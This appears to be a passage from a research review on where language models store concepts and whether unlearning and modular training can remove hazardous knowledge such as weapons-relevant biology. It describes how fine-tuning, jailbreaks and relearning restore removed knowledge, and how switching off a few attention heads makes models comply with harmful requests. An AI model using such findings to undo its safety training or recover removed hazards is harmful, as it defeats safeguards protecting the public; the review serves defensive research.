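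The measurements of MLP neurons in Gemma 3 fit a value between 0 and 1. Attention heads may behave differently, and the measurements covered all of the model's processing rather than one concept.

LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which Meta released in 2023, is the largest model in which any of these studies located a set of heads. The largest used to study deception for gain was GPT-OSS-20B, and the largest for harmful answers was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The searches for weapons knowledge used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the studies tested a frontier model, and $\alpha$ is so uncertain that extrapolating from these results to models many times larger would be guesswork. Only the companies that hold the weights could run these tests on closed models.

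### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer both questions by applying the same method and threshold to one family of models. Qwen2.5 would suit this because Alibaba released chat versions with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks should share a format and differ mainly in abstractness. For example, the model could choose between two answers based on a colour named earlier in the text, the language the user asked for, an instruction to lie, or a payment for misleading the user.

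The behaviour would have to be equally reliable at every model size, which is difficult because small models are bad at lying. Campbell and colleagues found that the prompts that made LLaMA-2-70b-chat lie worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and Huan and colleagues also found that larger models are better at lying. A weak behaviour in a small model could look concentrated because there is little of it to measure. Selecting questions as strictly as Huan and colleagues did would reduce this problem, though some comparisons might have to leave out the smallest models.

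For each task and model, the researchers would rank the heads and record how much of the behaviour changes as they patch more of them. Near the threshold, they would add heads one at a time instead of doubling the set. Huan and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best head at each step, but finding 12 heads this way among the 5,120 in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 61,000 tests. Attribution patching would be a more practical way to rank the heads.

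The experiment would need both noising and denoising, because larger models may have more backup heads. It should also include MLPs, because a fall in the number of heads could just mean that the computation has moved to the MLPs. Random heads from the same layers would serve as a control at every model size, since some models are more sensitive than others to any disturbance.

If abstract concepts are more spread out, the abstract tasks should need more heads than the concrete ones within each model. The change in each task's head count from one model size to the next would give $\alpha$ directly. Repeating the experiment in a second model family would be worth the extra work, because Qwen-7B and Llama-8B differed by a factor of four at nearly the same size.

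## Whether knowing the location makes removal work

A count of heads helps with removal only if the components that carry a concept are also the best ones to change. Many removal methods assume this, so they search for the weights that hold some knowledge and edit only those. The identity experiments by Ko and colleagues support this assumption, because forgetting worked better when applied to the MLP layers identified by tracing than to random layers or attention. Several controlled experiments contradict the assumption, and the disagreement depends partly on what researchers count as successful removal.

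### Facts that can be overwritten almost anywhere

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared location with editing success for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. One fact was that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. They used causal tracing to estimate how much information about each fact the MLP layers carried. They then used ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues that changes one matrix in a single MLP layer, to make the model answer "Sweden" instead. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

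$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

Facts were not reliably easier to overwrite at the layers where tracing found them. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

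Those two percentages make the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely. Tracing explained an additional 3.2% of the variance at most.

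Their explanation is that layers gradually add information to the residual stream, so a strong edit at one layer can override what several others have added. This changes the answer but can leave the weights that stored the original fact untouched.

One study trained probes to tell true answers from false ones in Alpaca-7B, chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes out of 1,024, and made the model more truthful by steering them. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated this with random heads, which worked much less well. They then replaced the simple steering with an edit optimised for whichever heads they were changing, and random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the selected set. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as the selected 16, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

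A control with random heads can therefore fail because the intervention suits those heads badly, even if a different intervention on them could change the behaviour. This weakens the evidence from steering, such as the sycophancy experiments, more than the evidence from ablation. An optimised edit can make almost any head write something new into the residual stream, but ablating a head can only remove what it was already contributing.

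### A test with planted knowledge

Hase and colleagues relied on causal tracing, which may be a bad way to locate facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by choosing the location themselves. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 90% of the material, then taught it the remaining 10% while changing only a random tenth of its MLP value vectors, the fixed vectors that active neurons add to the residual stream.

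Next, Lee and colleagues made the model forget that last 10%, changing either only the value vectors that had learned it or an equally large random set elsewhere. They then blended the weights of each unlearned model with its weights from before unlearning, in steps of 5%, and plotted forgetting against retention. They compared the resulting curves because more forgetting usually means more damage, so comparing two models at a single point can mislead. A larger area under the curve means a better trade-off.

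Knowing the location made no clear difference to how well removal worked. With the unlearning method NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the area was 0.619 with the true location and 0.625 with the random one. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. In a separate test, three published methods for finding the relevant vectors all gave a smaller area than random selection.

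In the random condition, though, the vectors that had learned about the authors stayed unchanged. The model stopped giving the answers because other vectors had changed. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting from the model's outputs, so their experiment shows that location matters little for getting a model to stop answering, but not which kind of forgetting would last.

### Lookup and extraction

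In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether forgetting lasts and found that it depended heavily on the location edited. They edited facts about which sports athletes play in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find where a model looks up the sport, they trained probes at every layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They compared these with components chosen by causal tracing, keeping the number of trainable weights the same.

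After editing the facts for a group of athletes, researchers retrained each model on the correct sports for half of the group and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned when they had used causal tracing to choose what to edit, compared with about 20% when they had edited the lookup MLPs. Only the edits to the lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple-choice questions. After the edits based on causal tracing, probes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

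Guo and colleagues argue that methods based on the output tend to find the components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing those components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where other components can still extract it. Their argument fits the view that heads move knowledge stored elsewhere, and it could explain why Hase and colleagues found tracing so unhelpful for choosing where to edit.

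The relearning result comes from only one of their tasks. When they changed the sport of every basketball player at once, the model relearned easily whichever components they had edited, because a few examples revealed the pattern. On a more varied set of facts, the model relearned almost nothing in any condition. Their method for finding lookup layers also needs a known set of possible answers, such as three sports, and weapons knowledge has no such set.

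### Why locating methods are hard to check

If one method places a fact about a pathogen in layer 12 and another places it in layer 20, comparing them shows only that they disagree. A researcher who treats one as the truth and scores the other against it is still measuring agreement, and both methods could be wrong. Editing can't show which method is right either, because edits can succeed in places that don't hold the fact.

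*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by fixing the storage location before the model sees the data, as Lee and colleagues did. But it uses individual weights throughout the network instead of MLP value vectors, and also measures whether existing unlearning methods change the right weights.

They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal data about 1,200 people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, drawn from everything except the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. On passages about someone in a group, training could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. With 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorised enough of the data to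 be useful.

The tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. For each type, Boglioni and colleagues selected 200 people whose details the model could recite, half to forget and half to keep. The people to forget came from three groups, and the people to keep came from another three.

### How precisely unlearning methods hit the target

To score precision, they gave each weight $i$ a number $s_i$ for how much unlearning had changed it, or for how far the change had reversed what the weight learned from the personal data. Precision is then the probability that a random weight inside the target region scores higher than a random weight outside it:

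$$\text{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid i \text{ inside},\ j \text{ outside})$$

Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the method changed weights without regard to where the data was. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of calculating $s_i$ and reported the most favourable result for each method.

They tested two methods that locate knowledge first, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and one that can change the whole network, SimNPO. They also tested OracleGrad, a very simple method that is given the true location and makes the answers to be forgotten less likely and the retained answers more likely. The table shows the results for email addresses, with the smaller model first in each pair.

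| Method | Precision (AUC) | Forgotten text still reproduced (%) | Retained text reproduced (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100 | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100 / 100 | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100 / 100 | −1.2 / −1.5 |

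The two methods that search for a location did no better than chance at finding it. SimNPO did barely better, and it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by almost 29 points. OracleGrad had high precision because it could change only the right weights. More importantly, with that restriction, even such a crude method could erase the email addresses with little other damage.

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on personal data about other people to see whether the erasure would last. They asked the models about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted how many had their details leaked at least once. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after OracleGrad.

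These results don't refute Lee and colleagues, because OracleGrad differed from the other methods in its training objective and the number of weights it could change, as well as in knowing the location. Boglioni and colleagues don't report a version of OracleGrad restricted to an equally large random set of weights, which is the comparison Lee and colleagues made. OracleGrad's advantage in durability was also uneven, since SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

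In a controlled experiment on the same models, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately identified where knowledge had been planted, but this didn't predict which intervention would work better. The best weights to edit varied with the unlearning objective and the type of personal data. Knowing the location may therefore be useful without being enough to decide where to edit.

### Scattered knowledge that could still be erased

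The three groups to forget occupied 15% of the eligible weights, or roughly 900 million in the larger model. Since these weights were chosen at random, every attention head outside the last two layers would have contained roughly 300,000 of them. This knowledge was spread across heads about as widely as it could be, and removing whole heads would have destroyed the model. OracleGrad could still erase much of it with little damage because it used a map of the individual weights.

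Diffuse knowledge can therefore still be removed if its location is known precisely enough. In early tests, Boglioni and colleagues also confined each group to randomly chosen whole heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorised the data about equally well. The same facts can look compact or diffuse when we count heads, depending on how training happened to store them.

The target weights are hard to locate. A classifier trained to spot them did little better than guessing, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy and coverage) of 0.485 compared with 0.438 for chance. When a model has learned about pathogens in ordinary training, nobody knows which weights hold that knowledge.

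Harmful knowledge may not have a distinct location in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues stored facts about the people to forget and the people to keep in separate weights, so they could erase one group without changing the weights assigned to another. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this separation, and facts about a dangerous virus could share weights with facts about a harmless related one. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge may not always be very localised in ordinary models.

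Their tests also never required a model to forget some information while keeping other information of the same type. A model that had to forget some people's email addresses, for example, was not tested on whether it kept other people's. They chose this design after some methods performed poorly when the types matched, so the benchmark is easier than deleting one person's email address while keeping everyone else's.

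### Damage from shared structure

The damage that removal does to a model may depend more on how much the target overlaps with other knowledge than on how many components hold it. Researchers call this overlap entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested its effect by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed.

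They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They steered what the models learned from biology articles into a small set of heads and neurons during a share of the training steps, which ranged from none in the first model to all in the sixth. They then measured how much the models' internal activity differed between biology articles and other articles. The difference grew as the share of steps with steering increased, mostly between 40% and 60%.

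They then used three standard methods to remove biology knowledge from all six models, without using any information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent lowers the probability that the model assigns to biology text, focusing on the words it predicts most confidently. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on biology text towards random directions. Weight divergence regularisation moves the weights away from their old values while training the model on text that covers the knowledge it should keep.

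At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much performance on unrelated text as the most separated models did, both with weighted gradient ascent and with RMU. With weight divergence regularisation, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. RMU reduced performance on unrelated text very little in any of the models, so its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms.

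Unlearning reduced performance more on medicine, chemistry and earth science than on unrelated subjects. These three subjects are close to biology, and the unlearning methods were given no examples from them to preserve. Separation also helped on these subjects with two of the methods, but the results for RMU were less clear.

The study supports the idea that entanglement causes damage, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues note that their training may have changed other properties of the models too. One is location, because the procedure that separated biology from other subjects also concentrated it in fewer components. The models were also very small by current standards. Still, the result suggests that finding a concept in only a few heads is weak evidence that it can be removed safely if those heads also handle ordinary biology.

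### Traces that survive unlearning

A model can stop generating text about a concept while the weights that encode it barely change. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, showed this with MLP value vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. To interpret a value vector $v$, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix $E$. The product $Ev$ has one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens can reveal what the vector promotes. One vector's top tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

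Each model had about 350,000 candidate vectors, which GPT-4 helped to sort. Hong and colleagues then added noise to the most promising ones and kept those for which the noise changed the model's answers about the matching concept but not about others. This left 285 vectors, which they call concept vectors. Each is a set of stored weights, unlike the directions that other researchers compute from a model's activity.

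They then applied common unlearning methods to each concept. Methods based on fine-tuning, such as gradient ascent and NPO, greatly changed the models' answers, but the cosine similarity between each vector before and after unlearning averaged 0.999. In Llama, the old and new lists of top tokens overlapped by at least 98%. MEMIT, which edits selected MLP layers directly, changed the vectors more.

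Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, could reactivate the vectors. In the ordinary Llama model, the average activation of ten chosen vectors on relevant questions was 2.50. Unlearning with one fine-tuning method reduced this to 2.14, but one jailbreak raised it to 3.51. When Hong and colleagues damaged the vectors directly, jailbreaks recovered much less, and the model still answered questions about other concepts well.

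That comparison favours direct damage, because Hong and colleagues had selected vectors for which damage was effective and specific. Concepts without such a vector may be much harder to erase. Damaging one vector also left part of the knowledge in place. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, Llama's answers about the target scored 0.53 after the damage, compared with 0.95 for unrelated questions. An unchanged vector is a good reason to doubt that a concept is gone, but a changed one doesn't prove that it is, because Hong and colleagues didn't look for traces in attention.

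### What to check before calling a concept removed

A team checking whether a concept has been removed should ask about it in new formats as well as new words. After unlearning with SimNPO, the smaller LACUNA model reproduced 18.0% of the forgotten email text when the questions were reworded, compared with 17.7% for the original wording, yet some addresses came back after further training. Multiple-choice questions, other languages, jailbreaks and questions that require inference are harder tests than paraphrases.

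Researchers should next check for relearning by retraining the model on part of the removed material and testing it on the rest, as Guo and colleagues did. If the retraining includes the tested facts, correct answers are weak evidence that those facts survived removal, because a model never trained on them before would learn them too. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a planted secret returned within one to three training steps whichever component the researchers had edited, but even the unedited model needed two. A useful control is to give the same retraining to a model that was never trained on the material, although building one is expensive for knowledge acquired in pretraining.

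Retraining often restores weapons knowledge that researchers have tried to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points where the removal method was RMU and by 30 where it was a variant of RMU. The study also distinguishes models that resist relearning from models so damaged that they may be unable to relearn anything.

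One proposed reason for such recoveries is that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily restores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that changing weaker directions instead greatly reduced recovery on the same two subjects. If this result is confirmed, the choice of direction may matter as much as the choice of layer or head.

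Looking for remaining traces requires access to the model's internals. Probes can test whether the removed information is still readable at any layer, and vocabulary projections can show whether individual MLP vectors still encode it. The search should also include attention and use more than one locating method, since each can miss traces. If the developer will release a compressed version, the search should cover that version too, because compression can undo some removals.

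Finally, the team should measure losses on benign knowledge as close to the target as possible. If the target is knowledge about dangerous pathogens, that means vaccine research, clinical microbiology and food safety. A broad test such as MMLU covers so many other subjects that it could hide serious damage to these. All the checks should use the same version of the model, because stronger unlearning usually improves scores on forgetting but lowers scores on nearby knowledge.

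## Training a model so that knowledge can be cut out

Ordinary training puts knowledge wherever it reduces the model's errors. Developers can also choose the location in advance, so how widely a model spreads a concept is partly a design decision. Boglioni and colleagues used masked training to set the location when they built their test of unlearning, and other groups have used similar training to make knowledge easier to delete.

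### Gradient routing

While a model learns to predict text, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments. A developer reserves part of the network for a subject such as virology, lets text labelled as virology change only that part, and deletes the part after training. In its simplest form, the update for a text $x$ is

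$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m(x) \odot \nabla L(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient and $m(x)$ is a mask that multiplies each entry of the gradient by 1 or 0. The mask is all ones for ordinary text. For labelled dangerous text, it is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others.

Suppose a model has one shared weight $a$ and one reserved weight $b$, both starting at zero, and has fully learned a dangerous fact when $a + b = 1$. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so deleting $b$ leaves half of the fact. With the mask, only $b$ rises, reaching 1, so deleting it removes the whole fact.

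The method also tolerates missing labels. If every second dangerous text is unlabelled, the unlabelled texts raise $a$ and $b$ equally, while the labelled ones raise only $b$. $a$ ends at about one third and $b$ at about two thirds, so deleting $b$ leaves about a third of the fact. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled texts, the shared weight would have learned the whole fact from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part can predict dangerous text, little error remains for the other weights to learn from.

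Absorption can also pull in more than the developer intended. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's residual stream, that dimension also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology text. A little further training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After retraining on two virology examples as well, the average error was 0.18 higher than at the start on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The effect was selective but modest, since an increase of 0.18 means that the model gave the right next word about 17% less probability.

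### One reserved head per layer

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version of the 2024 method called selective gradient masking. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP neurons. Each layer had 2,048 neurons in their 64-million-parameter model and 4,096 in their 254-million-parameter model. The 2024 method blocked gradients at the outputs of chosen layers, which disturbed the training of earlier layers and let some dangerous text change shared weights. The new method calculates the full gradient for dangerous text, then zeroes the entries for every weight outside the reserved parts.

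They also train the rest of the model to work without the reserved heads and neurons, which they switch off when training on text confidently labelled safe. When the label is uncertain, they train the whole model in the normal way.

To test the effect of mislabelling, they trained the smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the missed text had leaked into the shared weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

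Shilov and colleagues trained the larger model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared masking with two kinds of data filtering, which leaves text out of the training data. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text as well as the model trained with each method, so a high figure means a large loss of ability.

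| Text | Masking (%) | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99 | 95–96 | 95–96 |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38 | 7 | 67 |
| Culture, geography, history | 5 | −10 | −15 |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it made the model learn everything else more slowly. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general text because they were trained on more of it in the time that filtering saved.

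The removed knowledge was also slow to relearn. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model on biology. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. Part of the removal may still have been shallow, because the masked model at first recovered biology faster than a weakly filtered model of similar general ability, before the two converged.

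One variant left all the attention heads shared and masked only the first matrix of each MLP. At a given level of general ability, it removed less biology knowledge than full masking or either filter. This suggests that shared heads can retain some of the target knowledge, but the variant also left the second MLP matrix shared, so the heads may not have been responsible.

### Leaving attention shared

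In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) got good results without reserving any attention heads. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and on smaller collections about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Training on text about a sensitive subject always updated that subject's module, and about half the time it also updated the shared weights, including every attention head.

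Even so, deleting a module removed the subject about as well as never training the model on it, and left it about as hard to relearn. The heads had plenty of opportunity to learn virology, but whatever they learned was evidently of little use without the module, which fits the view that heads mainly move knowledge stored elsewhere.

When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, GRAM clearly beat filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as safe. They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to match its performance on the removed subjects, so a lower score is better. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85.

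Roland and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The relative gap between a model without a subject and an ordinary model widened with size, but they note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied the method to its production models when the results came out in July 2026.

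### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

These methods require training a model from scratch, so they don't help a developer who already has one. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move hazardous knowledge within three models that were already trained. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

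Jin and colleagues counted how often hazardous and ordinary text used each expert. In every layer, they copied the eight experts most associated with hazardous text and then scaled the originals to 30–70% of their strength. During further training, ordinary text could use and update only the original experts, and hazardous text could not update them. The hazardous knowledge in the originals faded because nothing reinforced it. Extra terms in the training objective led the router to send hazardous text to the copies.

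"Moving" is a loose description of this process. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the researchers set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so the new experts remained slightly altered copies while the originals lost the knowledge.

Much knowledge remained after Jin and colleagues deleted the new experts, so they then applied a light round of RMU to the remaining MLPs. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

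| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU baseline, then fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

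Deletion alone left between 65% and 84% of the above-chance score. The loss was specific to the new experts, since deleting the same number of random original experts in Intern-S2 barely changed the biology score. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they held knowledge that the rest of the model could readily use.

Jin and colleagues compared their method, REX, with nine other unlearning methods. In each setting, between two and five of the nine cut the model's score on at least one general test by more than half. Before further training, REX was about as effective as the best of the others. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, the models treated with REX had the lowest scores on hazardous questions in all six settings.

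That last result depends on who does the fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the complete model and then deleted those experts again. The router could send related text to the new experts, so much of what the model relearned disappeared with them. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the new experts. When the researchers fine-tuned the version without them, the biology scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their levels before the RMU step, which means that fine-tuning undid that step but not the deletion.

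The final biology scores were still lower than those of the other unlearning methods. But the fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so this was a test of ordinary further training. Deliberate retraining on hazardous text could well restore more of the removed knowledge.

Attention heads stay shared throughout. The researchers froze them while moving the knowledge and left them out of the RMU step, so any hazardous knowledge in the heads was still there after the experts were removed. Jin and colleagues say the remaining knowledge may be in attention, the original experts and the always-on MLPs, but their scores don't measure these separately. REX shows that a developer can remove a useful amount of knowledge without finding any relevant heads, but it doesn't show how much the heads retain.

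### Spreading refusal over more heads

A developer may instead want the abilities that a model should keep, such as refusing harmful requests, to be spread across many heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ranked heads by how strongly each one wrote along the refusal direction. Switching off a moderate number of the top heads, such as 50 of 1,024, made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

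Their remedy is to switch heads off at random during safety training. With a dropout rate of $p$, the output of head $h$ becomes

$$\tilde{a}_h = \frac{b_h}{1-p}\,a_h$$

where $b_h$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average output the same. If $p$ were 0.2 and refusal depended on a single head, the model would fail to refuse on one training example in five, and each failure would push other heads to learn the behaviour. If any one of three heads were enough, all three would be missing on fewer than one example in a hundred.

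After this training, the models kept refusing even with more heads switched off. They also resisted several kinds of adversarial prompt better, with little loss of general ability. These results support the idea that training can change how many heads a behaviour depends on. However, the ablation test ranks heads by a single refusal direction. If training spread refusal over several directions, the ranking would identify the important heads less reliably, and refusal would look more widely spread across heads than it is.

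Dropout of this kind could backfire if the same training examples taught an unwanted behaviour, since that behaviour would become harder to remove too.

### Making harm easier to separate

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead of the network. They wanted to improve methods that make a model safer by editing its internal activity. These methods often fail on unfamiliar adversarial prompts. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a simple boundary between a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests.

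For example, suppose two features can each be 1 or −1, and a request is harmful only when they differ. Harmful requests are then (1, −1) and (−1, 1), harmless ones are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both groups average (0, 0). The difference of means is zero, so it gives no concept vector, and no other single direction separates the groups either.

Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that, in the general case, completely erasing a concept distorts a representation at least as much as replacing the whole representation with a constant, which destroys all the other information in it. The theorem is false as stated. If one number in a representation tracks harm and an independent number tracks language, replacing only the first with its average erases the information about harm and preserves the information about language. Separating the two can still be difficult in a real model.

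Yang and colleagues' method, concept concentration, trains a model to name the concepts in a request, check whether any are unsafe, and only then answer or refuse. In the small example, this would add a third number that is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, so a single direction would separate them. They report that after this training, existing editing methods made four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters much more robust to adversarial prompts, while performance on maths and code stayed strong. A 2026 version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, reports the same overall result.

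The method makes harm easier for the model to detect and for engineers to act on, which is useful for refusal. But better separation doesn't mean the underlying facts are gone, as was also the case with the alignment training that seemed to make harmful answers more separable. In the example, someone could erase the third number, but a later layer could still compute the answer from the first two.

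### Knowing in advance what to isolate

Gradient routing, selective masking and GRAM require the developer to choose the subjects before training. If a new risk becomes apparent a year later, the knowledge will already be in the shared weights. REX can start from a finished model, but it still needs text that represents the hazard. For biology, Jin and colleagues used more than 150 million tokens of such text per model.

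A subject such as virology is also easier to label than a behaviour such as deception. Cloud and colleagues routed behaviour in a toy game by training an agent to reach two kinds of square and storing each skill in its own module. They could then keep the module for the desired square, even though they had labels for only a small share of the games. The game's rules identified the squares perfectly, but no comparable label exists for a deceptive thought.

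Labels for real text are also poor. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. Absorption helps when labels are missing at random, as they mostly were in the controlled tests. A real classifier may consistently miss one type of document, such as routine laboratory manuals that contain a dangerous passage. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question. If the missed documents don't resemble any of the labelled ones, the reserved part may not absorb them.

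### Knowledge shared with legitimate work

Even perfect labels wouldn't separate facts that both vaccine researchers and weapons makers need. Jin and colleagues reduced the Intern-S2 model's accuracy on MMLU's biology and health questions to 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a model that received only the same RMU treatment. On all other subjects, the two models scored 83.2% and 84.2%. A public model with such a gap would be noticeably less useful to a medical student.

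One response is to keep both versions and give the complete model to vetted users. The complete model must then be good at the sensitive subject, but strict isolation can prevent that. Before deletion, the masked Wikipedia model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Looser isolation reduced that figure to 30%, but deletion then removed somewhat less biology. GRAM and REX came closer to combining a capable complete model with effective removal. After fine-tuning, the complete REX models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below ordinary fine-tuned models on hazardous questions.

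### Rebuilding a missing fact

A model may also be able to work out a deleted fact from facts it still has, as in the tests on invented people. In one example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an unlearned model no longer reliably placed Bridgewater Township in Somerset County, New Jersey. It retained the facts that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which together make the deleted fact likely.

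Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for facts from which a model could infer a deleted one, and try to prevent the inference with as few further deletions as possible. For example, after a model is made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter novels are siblings, it could still infer this if it has also learned that Arthur is the father of both and Molly the mother of both. Preventing this requires deleting at least one fact about each parent. The method chooses the set of facts in which the model has the lowest total confidence, on the assumption that losing them does the least harm.

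In tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that facts could often still be inferred when only the facts themselves had been targeted. They also found routes to these facts through people whom the model had not mentioned in its answers, but whose names they could decode from its internal activity. Their method can block only the routes it finds, and a model that reasons better will have more routes.

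Many of the facts that support hazardous biology are in ordinary textbooks. Removing a whole subject, as GRAM and REX do, should block more ways to recover the hazardous knowledge than deleting individual facts does, because it also removes related knowledge. The resulting damage to the model's knowledge of medicine and general biology is part of the reason the removal is harder to reverse.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When a reader raised this problem, Roland and colleagues replied that removal still helps, because the user has to provide a lot of material and the developer of a closed model can monitor it. Nobody can monitor that material once the weights are public.
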